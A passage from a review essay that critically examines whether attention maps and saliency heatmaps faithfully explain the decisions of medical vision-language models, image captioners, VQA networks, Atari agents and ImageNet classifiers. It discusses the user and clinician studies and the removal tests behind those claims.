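The rank correlation between the effect of covering a patch and its attention weight was between −0.05 and −0.17 for the three main versions of MedGemma, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, which was tested on a coarser grid. For LLaVA-RAD it was 0.14, but covering patches hardly affected that model. It gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so its attention map can't explain much.

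These negative correlations are small, and they turned slightly positive for MedGemma on another dataset, so attention hardly predicted which patches mattered. Integrated gradients did no better, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 when the direction of each patch's effect was ignored. CheXagent, a specialist model, doesn't provide a suitable attention map, so the researchers covered the radiologist's box instead. This affected the model's answers more than covering a random area on one dataset, but not reliably on another.

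Sadanandan and Behzadan report that every vision-language model failed at least one check, while both control classifiers passed all three. The controls' passes are less well documented than the models' failures, because the correlations listed for the covering test include only vision-language models. In an insertion test on the DenseNet, the heatmap's order beat a random order by 0.024. This difference was statistically significant, but the largest effect among the vision-language models was the same size.

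The contrast shows that heatmaps can match radiologists' outlines on these X-rays better than chance, so the images and the measures aren't responsible for every failure. That isn't enough to conclude that attention is a worse explanation than Grad-CAM, because the controls differ from the vision-language models in architecture, training and task, as well as in the kind of heatmap. Within MedGemma, saliency methods failed along with attention, which suggests the problem isn't limited to attention weights.

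The audit provides even less evidence about attention pooling. The audited maps average the attention from the last word of the question to the image over many heads in layers 10 to 20 of a language model. By that point, information from the image may already have reached the answer through other words. A direct comparison would require training an attention-pooling classifier on the same X-rays, then testing its attention weights and its Grad-CAM maps with the same covered patches.

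### Class maps without attention

A classifier can also produce its explanation without attention weights. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, changed the end of two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. These normally merge the grid into a single vector before classifying it. Soft-CAM classifies every cell first, which gives one map of scores per class, and then averages each map to get the class score:

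$$s_c=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}A_{c,i}.$$

Here $A_{c,i}$ is the evidence for class $c$ in cell $i$, and it can be negative. The map therefore shows exactly how the evidence from each cell adds up to the score, like the patch scores in an additive model. ResNet-50 has a single linear layer after its average, so classifying before averaging gives the same function as classifying afterwards. This change makes each cell's contribution visible without restricting the model. In VGG-16, which has further layers, the order does change the function.

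Accuracy hardly changed on photographs of the retina, cross-sectional retinal scans and chest X-rays. It rose from 90.7% to 91.5% for VGG-16 on the photographs and fell from 95.3% to 94.2% for ResNet-50 on the X-rays. Penalizing the size of the map values made the maps sparser at similar accuracy. Djoumessi and Berens then removed square patches of the image in order of their map values. In this test, the sparse maps generally beat five saliency methods on the retinal scans and X-rays, but the best saliency methods did slightly better on the retinal photographs.

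Djoumessi and Berens also compared the maps with lesions that clinicians had marked. The most faithful explanation did not always match these marks best, and they suggest that the networks may rely on signals clinicians don't see. The maps' low resolution could also contribute. The final grid is about 16 by 16 cells, and each cell draws on a large part of the image, so the map gives each cell's exact share of the score but shows only roughly which places in the image contributed to it.

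## Comparisons with human judgement and studies of people who use attention maps

Researchers have compared attention maps with regions that people marked, and have tested whether seeing the maps helps people with tasks such as predicting a model's mistakes. Agreement with the marked regions is evidence that a map is plausible, and better performance by people who see the map is evidence that it is useful. However, a map can be plausible or useful without being faithful to how the model made its decision.

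### Attention maps and object boxes

Xu and colleagues judged their captioner's attention maps by eye. Pandey and colleagues measured how well the maps from a captioner of the same design matched the objects it named. They used COCO photographs, which come with boxes around 80 kinds of object, and listed words for each kind, such as "man", "girl" and "people" for a person. Whenever the captioner produced one of these words, they compared its attention map at that step with the box around the object.

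To do this, they enlarged the 14 by 14 grid of weights to the size of the photograph and computed the cosine similarity between the enlarged grid and an image that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The similarity is 1 if the weights are equal inside the box and 0 elsewhere, and it is 0 if no weight falls inside the box. It averaged 0.54 for the full attention map and 0.24 for a map with equal weights on 20 random cells.

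These two figures aren't comparable, because the cosine favours maps that cover more of the picture. If the box fills a share $q$ of the picture, a map with equal weights on $k$ random cells out of 196 has an average cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,q}{196}}.$$

A completely flat map ($k=196$) therefore scores about 3.1 times as much as 20 random cells. Since the random cells averaged 0.24, a flat map would have averaged about 0.75, well above the trained map's 0.54, so that score alone isn't enough to conclude that the captioner found the object.

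Pandey and his co-authors also tested a map that put equal weights on the 20 cells with the most attention, and it scored 0.43. This is the fair map to compare with the random one, because the two differ only in the position of their cells. The captioner's highest weights therefore tended to fall on the object it was naming, although its training data contained no boxes.

But Pandey and his co-authors didn't test a map with 20 cells in the middle of the photograph. Photographers often put their subject there, so such a map would probably score above 0.24 without using the photograph or the word. Harvey and colleagues found that, on CT scans, a fixed curve centred on the middle slice located disease better than existing attention models.

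Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, used a measure that is less generous to flat maps. Their "attention correctness" is the share of the total weight that falls inside the box, so a flat map scores the box's share of the picture. They trained Xu and colleagues' captioner on Flickr30k, a set of photographs in which people had drawn boxes for the noun phrases in the captions. When they made the captioner output the human captions, correctness averaged 0.38, against 0.32 for a flat map. When it wrote its own captions, they scored only phrases that also appeared in a human caption, and the figures were 0.52 and 0.40. The table splits these phrases by the size of the box:

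| Box | Flat map | Ordinary attention | Attention trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Large | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

For small objects, the ordinary captioner put twice as much weight inside the box as a flat map would, but three-quarters of its weight still fell outside. Liu and his co-authors didn't test a centred map either.

The last column comes from a captioner trained with an extra penalty that pulled its attention weights towards the boxes. Its captions improved slightly, from 20.1 to 21.0 on BLEU-4, which measures how much they overlap with human captions in sequences of up to four words. Liu and his co-authors also found that the third of the pictures with the highest correctness had better captions (28.1) than the third with the lowest (25.4). They take this to mean that more correct attention leads to better captions.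 However, a large box raises correctness whatever the model does, so the top third may contain more pictures dominated by one easily described object.

### Where people look to answer a question

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected maps from people instead of using boxes. They showed online workers a blurred picture, a question about it and the correct answer. The workers rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. Other people answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0% from the originals.

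Das and his co-authors then compared the human maps with the attention maps of two kinds of question-answering network. They ranked the cells of a 14 by 14 grid by each map and computed the correlation between the rankings. They also tested a model that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds, without a question. The last column of the table excludes every human map that correlated positively with a centred map:

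| Compared with a human map | All pictures | Off-centre human maps only |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Co-attention network (question level) | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Prediction of free viewing | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Centred map | 0.46 | – |
| Another person's map | 0.62 | – |

A map that highlighted only the centre of the picture agreed with people much better than either network's attention did, so the lack of this comparison in the captioning studies is a serious gap.

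Das and his co-authors find the last column promising, because the co-attention network does better there than the prediction of free viewing. But excluding the central human maps removes an unfair advantage and also penalises any map that favours the middle, since the remaining human maps lie mostly away from the middle. The prediction of free viewing has a correlation of 0.88 with the centred map, so its negative score is almost inevitable. The co-attention network's 0.11 suggests that its attention carries some information about the question, though not much.

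Researchers who compared people with networks that answer questions about images conclude that the networks don't seem to attend to the same regions as people. This difference doesn't make the attention maps unfaithful, because the networks may rely on the background or on the wording of the question.

### Sensible maps that miss the influential word

People can also accept a model's attention maps even when the maps reveal little about which words influenced it. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained recurrent classifiers to decide how one party in a sentence feels about another. In one of their datasets, MPQA, annotators had marked the words that express the feeling. The researchers trained one version of the classifier in the ordinary way and another with a penalty that pulled its attention weights towards the marked words.

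Crowd workers saw maps from both versions, for examples that both had classified correctly. They found 87.9% of the ordinary maps and 93.3% of the trained ones to be sensible explanations. When asked to compare the two, they preferred the trained map in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 18.0%, with the rest tied.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and his co-authors replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word. They defined the most influential word as the one whose replacement lowered the classifier's confidence most. The trained version's attention ranked this word 17th on average, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total weight. Zhong and his co-authors conclude that attention did worse than chance, for which they give a figure of 0.5.

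However, the chance figure is too low when the weights are concentrated on a few words. Suppose a sentence has four words with weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the influential word is equally likely to be any of them. The total weight of the words ranked above it is then 0, 0.64, 0.88 or 0.97, which averages 0.62. With four nearly equal weights, the average would be about 0.38, and it approaches 0.5 only as the sentence gets longer. A score of 0.688 may therefore be no worse than chance. The main point still holds, because a reader would have had to go through 17 words to find the most influential one in maps that workers nearly always found sensible.

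On a second dataset, about whether one party helps or harms another, training on the marked words did improve faithfulness. For correct predictions, the most influential word moved from about eighth place in the attention ranking to second. Accuracy also rose, from 80.4% to 88.7%. Annotators marked fewer than two words per example on average in this dataset, but more than four in MPQA. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer marked passages in MPQA include words the classifier doesn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Training a model to agree with people can thus lead it to rely on the same words they do, but confirming that it does requires testing the model.

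Some measures of agreement are described as measures of faithfulness. Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci (2024), in *Faithful Attention Explainer*, built a system that writes sentences explaining an image classifier's decisions, such as one that identifies birds. To calculate their "faithful explanation rate", they find the part of the bird closest to the peak of a Grad-CAM heatmap, then check whether the sentence describes that part in the words people used. The rate rose from 39.4 to 44.3 when they replaced the system's own attention weights with the Grad-CAM heatmap. But Grad-CAM also determines which part counts as correct, so some improvement was to be expected. The measure doesn't involve changing the picture to see whether the classifier used that part.

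### Predicting when a model will fail

If attention maps explain a model's decisions, we might expect people who see them to predict its behaviour better. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this for heatmaps with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none of whom had a background in computer vision. The model was VGG-16, trained to identify birds. One group saw only pictures and the model's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how much a concept like "striped" mattered or what change to the picture would have changed the label.

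Afterwards, the participants judged which pictures the model would classify correctly. Justified positive trust is the percentage of the model's correct cases that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the percentage of its errors that the participant expected to be errors. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two, so it doesn't reward blind trust. Someone who always expects the model to be right scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, the same total that someone tossing a coin would get on average.

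Trust and reliance didn't differ significantly between the heatmap groups and the group without explanations, whereas two of the other kinds of explanation did significantly better. Akula and Zhu give no figures for these results, so it is unclear how large a benefit the study could have missed. In another test, participants saw predictions and explanations from three networks that had all labelled the picture correctly, and rated how reliable each network was. Heatmaps didn't help them tell the better networks from the worse ones. Participants rated the heatmaps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

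In "Attention cannot be an Explanation", Akula and Zhu use "attention" to refer to five saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and LIME. They didn't test soft attention, and the model they used, VGG-16, has no attention layer. Their results suggest that heatmaps can be a poor way to teach people when a model will fail. A perfectly faithful attention map might have the same problem, because it too would show only where the information came from.

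Studies of visual question answering tested attention maps from models with attention layers. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) trained people on 50 examples to predict when a network called Vicki would fail, and showed some of them Vicki's attention over the picture and the question. The paper suggests that such explanations may not yet help teams of people and AI because they don't help people predict what the AI will do. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) similarly found that existing explanations didn't make Vicki's answers or failures more predictable, but that approaches that treated the network as a black box did.

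*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports how well people predicted whether another question-answering model would answer correctly. People who saw only the picture and the question were right in 57.18% of cases, and those who also saw an attention map were right in 56.87%. Adding a second map, of regions likely to cause errors, was especially helpful when the attention map covered the relevant region but the model's answer was wrong.

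A plausible map can help and mislead at the same time. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a dog's collar and answers "red" although the collar is blue, while the map is bright over the collar. The map helps the viewer find the collar, but it also makes the wrong answer look well founded. The map may still be faithful, in that it shows where the model got its information. If people can't use a map to predict the model's errors, that is therefore evidence that the map isn't useful for that purpose, not that it is unfaithful.

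### Readers who see only the attended words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an explanation as a message. An explainer picks a few words from a text, and a reader who sees only those words tries to guess the classifier's output. Explanations are rated by how often the guess matches that output. Two annotators served as readers for 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs, and they saw the chosen words in shuffled order. For a review, most methods chose five words. For a sentence pair, readers saw the second sentence in full and usually four words from the first.

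The table shows how often readers' guesses matched the classifier's output and how often they matched the true label. The erasure method repeatedly blanks the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier, so it also depends on attention.

| Words chosen by | Reviews: classifier's output | Reviews: true label | Pairs: classifier's output | Pairs: true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 89.25% | 88.25% | 72.00% | 82.75% |
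| Erasure | 89.25% | 86.25% | 72.50% | 83.50% |
| Gradient × input | 73.50% | 73.00% | 65.75% | 76.75% |
| Trained explainer | 96.75% | 89.25% | 58.00% | 70.00% |

On both tasks, people recovered the classifier's output more often from the most attended words than from the words with the largest gradients. This result, for classifiers with ordinary soft attention, is the most favourable to attention in any of these user studies. A simple machine reader was also tested with random words, but the people were not. On the full set of film reviews, the machine reader matched the classifier in 93% of cases with attended words and 67% with random ones. On sentence pairs, the rates were much closer, at 79% and 76%, and the reader reached about 74% when given only the second sentence.

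The results for sentence pairs also show a weakness of the test. With attended words, readers matched the true label 82.75% of the time and the classifier's output 72.00% of the time, so they were probably solving the task themselves instead of working out what the classifier would do. On reviews, the classifier is usually right, so a reader who recognises a negative review from "boring" and "waste" will usually match its output too. The test shows that attended words are informative about the label, but not that the classifier relied on them, since any method that picked out obvious sentiment words would do well.

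Treviso and Martins trained the explainer in the last row of the table together with a machine reader to communicate the classifier's output. To discourage secret codes, they banned very common words such as "the" and usually hid the classifier's output from the explainer during training. They also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal features, to keep the explanation connected with the model. For reviews, it needed fewer than three words on average and beat attention by a wide margin. For sentence pairs, the machine reader recovered the classifier's output in 93.5% of cases, but people managed only 58%. Training had evidently produced a code between the explainer and the machine reader that meant little to people. An explainer can therefore succeed at passing on a label because it was trained to communicate, even if the words it selects did not determine the classifier's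 decision.

### Studies with clinicians

Studies with medical specialists more often test whether a heatmap looks right than whether it helps. In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett’s esophagus pathology*, a pathologist reviewed attention maps from five models on the same four slides. The maps covered part of the diagnostically relevant tissue but missed some relevant structures, and some models' maps were much more focused than others'. A visual review can't show whether the maps differ because the models used different tissue or because some maps misrepresent what their models used. *Synergistic H&E and IHC image analysis by AI predicts cancer biomarkers* presents attention heatmaps as a guide to how its model makes decisions, but leaves systematic evaluation of the highlighted regions by pathologists to future studies.

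*HiGATE* presents a tissue classifier that uses attention over a graph linking cells to larger structures. Five pathologists rated the diagnostic relevance of explanations for 150 tissue patches, giving the model's own explanations an average of 4.1 out of 5 and Grad-CAM's 2.6. Shuffling the features of the 10% of cells ranked most important reduced accuracy by 61.3%, compared with 18.7% for randomly chosen cells. The ratings show that pathologists found the explanations plausible, and the shuffling shows that the highlighted cells mattered to the model. However, random selection is a fairly weak baseline, as it was in the removal tests on images.

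Ratings of trust need the same care. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three blood specialists rated Grad-CAM heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions without seeing the true label. One statement they rated was that the heatmap increased their trust in the prediction. A high rating would be desirable only when the prediction was correct, since otherwise the heatmap would have made an error more convincing.

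*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* tested how well three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without and then with a Grad-CAM heatmap. With the heatmap, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But they always saw the heatmap on their second reading of an image, so some of the gain may come from having seen the image before. A second group reading the images twice without heatmaps would have measured that effect. Even if the heatmap caused the whole gain, this would show only that it pointed radiologists to tumours, not that the classifier had relied on the pixels it highlighted.

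In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, six radiologists diagnosed breast tumours from ultrasound images with and without help from a model. One senior radiologist's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.8% with the model. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the model's predictions. The radiologists had also been advised that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edge or was mostly blue. This advice could be useful even if the highlighted pixels had no influence on the prediction, provided that such heatmaps tend to accompany errors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose random highlights on punctuation marks help its users in the same way.

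## The same attention mechanism in game-playing agents and in an image classifier

In 2019, researchers at DeepMind built soft attention into an agent for Atari video games, and an overlapping group moved the attention layer into an image classifier. The two models learn in different ways and produce different outputs, but their attention layers are almost identical. This makes them useful to compare when asking whether attention maps explain an agent's actions any better than a classifier's labels.

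### Four queries per step

At each step, Mott and colleagues' agent receives one colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn it into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key vector with 8 features and a value vector with 120, and each vector also contains 64 fixed numbers that encode the cell's position.

A second recurrent network, the controller, computes four queries from its state after the previous step. The score of cell $i$ for query $\mathbf{q}^n$ is the dot product of the query with the cell's key, $e_i^n=\mathbf{q}^n\cdot\mathbf{k}_i$. For each query, the usual softmax then gives an attention map, and the usual weighted sum gives an output vector, called an answer.

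The controller receives the four answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and produces the action probabilities and a value estimate. A new frame can affect these outputs only through the four answers, whereas in the captioner of Xu and colleagues the image could also affect the output through the starting state.

A weighted sum doesn't record the positions of the vectors it combines, so the value vectors include position numbers. An answer can then give the controller the location of a matching cell, even if the cells' other features are all the same. The weights themselves therefore carry information, as they did in the text classifiers that received a second sentence only through the weights.

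Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 games and reported scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The agent's median score was 407%, against 285% for a deeper network without attention or memory and 45% for a baseline with memory but no attention. In some games the agent did much worse than the deeper network, scoring 12% against 5,885% in *Chopper Command*. These scores show that four weighted sums can pass on enough information to play most of the games well. Like a classifier's accuracy, they are little evidence of what the attention maps mean.

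### Maps that follow enemies and planned paths

In most games, the maps were bright over the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the displayed score. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Alien*, attention moved along the corridors ahead of the character, and when it reached a ghost, the character took another path. Mott and colleagues interpret this as forward planning.

Mott and colleagues also describe "trip wires", patches of attention on empty parts of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, two such patches accompanied the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one of them. A removal test would not detect this, because blurring or deleting a patch of empty black screen leaves it unchanged. Attention maps may therefore show something that saliency maps can't. One could test this by placing bullets inside and outside the patch, at equal distances from the ship,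 and comparing the responses. Mott and colleagues instead show examples from ordinary play.

The design also allows them to ask why the attention fell on a particular cell. Each rating is the sum of a part that depends on the cell's contents and a part that depends only on its position:

$$e_i=\mathbf{q}_{\text{what}}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i^{\text{content}}+\mathbf{q}_{\text{where}}\cdot\mathbf{s}_i .$$

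They coloured each cell by the difference between the two parts. In the racing game *Enduro*, one query mainly tracked a fixed area in front of the car, while another switched from scanning the horizon to following approaching cars. But adding the same constant to every rating does not change the softmax output. If the content part were 5 in every cell, it would have no effect on the map, yet the colouring would still attribute the attention in every cell to it. Comparing how much each part varies across the screen would avoid this problem, though it would still explain only the attention map, not the agent's choice of action.

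Mott and colleagues concede that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". They offer three tests to show that the maps still indicate what the agent uses.

### Cutting off the small weights

The most quantitative of the three sets small attention weights to zero. For each map, it removes every weight below a tenth of the largest one, rescales the rest to sum to one, and lets the trained agent play on. The results are averages over 15 runs with the cut-off and 15 without:

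| Game | Score with the cut-off, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

None of the games shows a clear loss. If the uncertainties are standard errors and independent, the average over the four games is 98% with an error of about 9 points, so a loss of up to about a fifth is still possible. Mott and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly uses information from the bright regions, and that looking at the map is a reliable way to see what information it uses.

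How much this proves depends on how much weight the cut-off removed, which Mott and colleagues don't report. Suppose one of the 540 cells has a weight of 0.90 and the others share the rest equally. The cut-off then removes 10% of the total weight, and a drop in the agent's score would be surprising. If the brightest cell has a weight of only 0.02 and the others again share the rest equally, the cut-off removes 98%, and an unchanged score would be impressive. If all the cells have equal weights, it removes nothing. Mott and colleagues found both sharply peaked and diffuse maps in the frames they examined, and they say that the weights outside the attended areas are very close to zero. The test was therefore probably easy to pass for the peaked maps, and the cut-off may have removed little from the diffuse ones.

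This tests sufficiency, so it doesn't show that the bright cells are necessary. In text classifiers, Serrano and Smith removed the largest weights first. The same could be done here by zeroing the brightest cells and comparing the effect with that of zeroing other cells with the same total weight. The cut-off test also doesn't show which bright cell mattered. If a map is bright over both the ship and an enemy, the score would stay the same even if the agent ignored one of them.

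The score is also a coarse measure. An agent can move left instead of right in many frames without losing points, so the cut-off could change many actions without changing the score. Comparing the action probabilities with and without the cut-off in the same frames would reveal such changes.

### Blurring the screen and adding a fish

The second test changes the picture. Mott and colleagues let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then blurred the last frame around one point at a time and measured the change in the action probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$:

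$$S(\text{point})=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\boldsymbol{\pi}(\text{blurred frame})-\boldsymbol{\pi}(\text{frame})\rVert^2 .$$

They did the same for the value estimate. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* frame they show, the blur-based map for the actions matched one attention map, and the one for the value estimate matched another, which highlighted regions further ahead. This is better evidence than the cut-off test because the change passes through the whole network. It is also the only one of the three that separates the two outputs, and suggests that a bright region may have affected the agent's estimate of future points more than its choice of action.

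However, the agreement was judged by eye on example frames, without a correlation over many frames or a comparison with a random map. Squaring the change removes its sign, so the test doesn't show whether a ghost made turning left more or less likely. The test also blurs only the last frame, so the agent's memory still contains the sharp version from a moment earlier, and the test may underestimate the importance of anything that stays still.

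In the third test, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the frames of *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine shoots at enemies. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happened during training. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the submarine moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the pixels, and the submarine turned back and fired again.

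The fish must have influenced the actions through the attention layer, since the frame has no other route to them. But the information could have come from the brightest cells in the attention map or from others nearby. An agent without attention might also have shot at the fish, so the shooting alone is not evidence that the map explains the agent's decision. Mott and colleagues also show this sequence only once. A stronger test would add fish at many positions and check whether the agent shoots more often at the ones it attends to. It would then set the attention weights on an attended fish to zero and check whether the agent stops shooting at it.

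*Seaquest* is also an awkward choice of game because agents of the same design can evidently end up playing it very differently. Mott and colleagues report a score of 546% for the attention agent in their main results, but 28% in a comparison with simpler attention designs, where an agent whose queries never changed reached 1,436%. One agent's response to one fish may therefore not be typical.

### What a cell's vector contains

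None of the three tests establishes that the weight on a cell refers only to the part of the screen beneath it. The cells are 8 pixels apart, but the layers before the attention step combine information from an area of about 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame into each cell. Such mixing between regions also makes other attention maps hard to read, although here it is fairly local.

Memory makes the information in each cell less local. The recurrent layer on the grid combines each cell with the previous state of its neighbours, so information can spread by one cell per step. It could in principle cross the entire screen in about 25 steps, which is less than two seconds of play because the agent takes one step for every four frames of the game. A bright cell may therefore hold information about a bullet that was somewhere else a second ago. This helps the agent estimate the bullet's speed,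 but the map would show only the cell's position.

The controller also has a memory, and the current maps show only what entered the controller at this step. If it received information about a ghost ten steps ago, the ghost can affect the present action even though the current map is dark over it. A complete explanation of an action might therefore need the maps from many earlier steps and an account of what the controller kept from each.

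### The same layer on ImageNet

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) adapted this design to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The encoder is ResNet-152, a very deep convolutional network, which they altered to produce a 28 by 28 grid instead of the usual 7 by 7. The controller again sends four queries per step, but the photograph never changes, and the model produces its label after 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The 16-step model therefore has 64 attention maps for a single label.

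The controller always begins from the same learned state, so the first four queries are identical for every photograph. Later queries depend on the earlier answers and on the class scores from the previous step. The maps can therefore depend on the model's provisional label, unlike those of a plain attention pooling layer, but they still can't mark a region as evidence against a class.

Zoran and colleagues wanted a classifier that resists adversarial images. An attacker slightly changes the pixels, here by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels each, to push the model towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack takes many small steps, each guided by the gradient. All the models in the table had trained on images altered in this way, the last three with stronger attacks. DENOISE was the most robust earlier model.

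| Model | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy after 1,000 attack steps | Attacks that produced the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.7% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
| Attention, 2 steps | 72.3% | 34.0% | 50.4% |
| Attention, 16 steps | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152, stronger training | 63.6% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| DENOISE, stronger training | 66.0% | 43.4% | 32.5% |
| Attention, 16 steps, stronger training | 64.6% | 46.1% | 24.9% |

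The attention models were more robust, and more steps helped, though most of the improvement came between two and four steps. Zoran and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary ResNet also received the finer grid, so part of the gain could come from the grid. These results concern only the labels, and a classifier can resist attacks even if its attention maps don't show why it chose a label.

The evidence about the maps is a single example, in which an attack made the 16-step model label a photograph as a bloodhound. Some of the attention maps stayed on the main object, but others moved to a group of branches in the background that the attack had made look slightly like a dog. Zoran and colleagues say this resemblance was enough to draw the attention away and cause the wrong label.

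The attention and the label changed together in this example, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The attack also changed the value vectors, which might have produced the wrong label even with the original attention weights. One could check by running the attacked photograph with the original photograph's attention weights at every step. If the right label returned, the displaced attention would be responsible for the error. Running the original value vectors with the displaced weights would show whether moving the attention is enough to cause the error.

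Zoran and colleagues didn't repeat the cut-off test on the classifier, either in the main text or in the supplement. The supplement adds stronger attacks, attacks from several starting points and more example images. So the claim that the maps show what the model uses has slightly more support for the agent than for the classifier, but this is because the test was run only on the agent, and the classifier might have passed it too.

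### Agreement with players' eyes

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) compared maps from several agent designs with recordings of where people looked while playing. DAQN, adapted from an earlier agent, uses ordinary soft attention. RS-PPO also normalises its weights, but passes on the weighted vectors without adding them up. Their own two designs multiply each cell's features by a positive number, and these numbers don't sum to one. The sparse version keeps the cells separate, while the dense version adds them up.

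The table gives their strictest measure, shuffled AUC. It is the probability that a map is brighter at a point where the player looked in that frame than at a point where players looked in other frames. A map that always highlights the middle of the screen scores no better than chance, which is 0.5.

| Design | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
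| DAQN (soft attention) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| RS-PPO | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Own design, sparse | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Own design, dense | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Nikulin and colleagues correctly say that none of the models was a clear winner. They also say that all the models did better than random, but this isn't true of every game, since two figures are below 0.5 and the soft attention agent was at chance in *Seaquest*.

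This control for central bias makes the comparison fairer than the early ones for captioners, but it still measures plausibility. People have to look directly at an object to see it sharply, whereas an agent's encoder processes the whole screen at once. The frames also came from games played by people, so they may include situations the agents rarely reached.

In these designs, a meaningful map conflicts with a good score. When the sparse design summed its cells, its score fell from 5,094 to 1,917 in *Enduro* and from 9,359 to 1,847 in *Space Invaders*. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the sum discards information about where things are, the problem that the position numbers in the DeepMind agent are meant to solve. Without the sum, the next layer has separate parameters for each cell and can undo the weighting. If attention multiplies a cell by 0.1 and the next layer multiplies it by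 10, the cell has as much influence as before. A dark region on such a map may therefore still have a large effect on the agent's choice of action.

### Claims that fail when the game changes

People who watch an agent's heatmaps usually describe a strategy, such as aiming at a gap or avoiding a ghost. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to test it. Nine claims were based on attention maps, all from Mott and colleagues or Nikulin and colleagues, and none had been tested. The pasted fish isn't on the list, because it supports a more general claim than the planned paths or trip wires.

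Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims, using versions of *Breakout* and *Amidar* in which they could change the game state and redraw the screen. The agents had no attention layer, so the heatmaps were three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, on blurring and on hiding whole objects.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Heatmaps often light up over a gap in the wall, but the brightness changed when the bricks moved sideways and when the ball, paddle and bricks were all mirrored. This is evidence against people's inference that the agent has learned to aim the ball through such gaps. If it had, the heatmap should still highlight the gap after the bricks move sideways.

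In heatmaps for *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the points the agent earned, by different amounts, but the heatmaps hardly changed. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in points and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The agent did rely on the score in some way, but the heatmaps didn't show how much each change would reduce the points it earned.

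The third claim was that enemies become brighter on the maps as they come closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Object-based maps showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance. On the blur-based maps, closer enemies were slightly brighter in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32, but moving the enemies had no consistent effect on their brightness.

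Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. This seems right, though their results count more against how people interpret heatmaps than against the heatmaps themselves. A map could correctly show that the network responds strongly to a gap on the right and weakly to one on the left, but this would not show that the agent has a general concept of a gap. The claims about planned paths and trip wires involve the same kind of inference from attention maps, so they need the same kind of test. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would work less well on agents with memory, such as this one.

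### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later research has connected heatmaps with behaviour more systematically. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the relevance of all the pixels in an object, such as the paddle, and average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They repeat this during training to show how an agent's reliance on each object seems to develop. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in relevance must come from the network.

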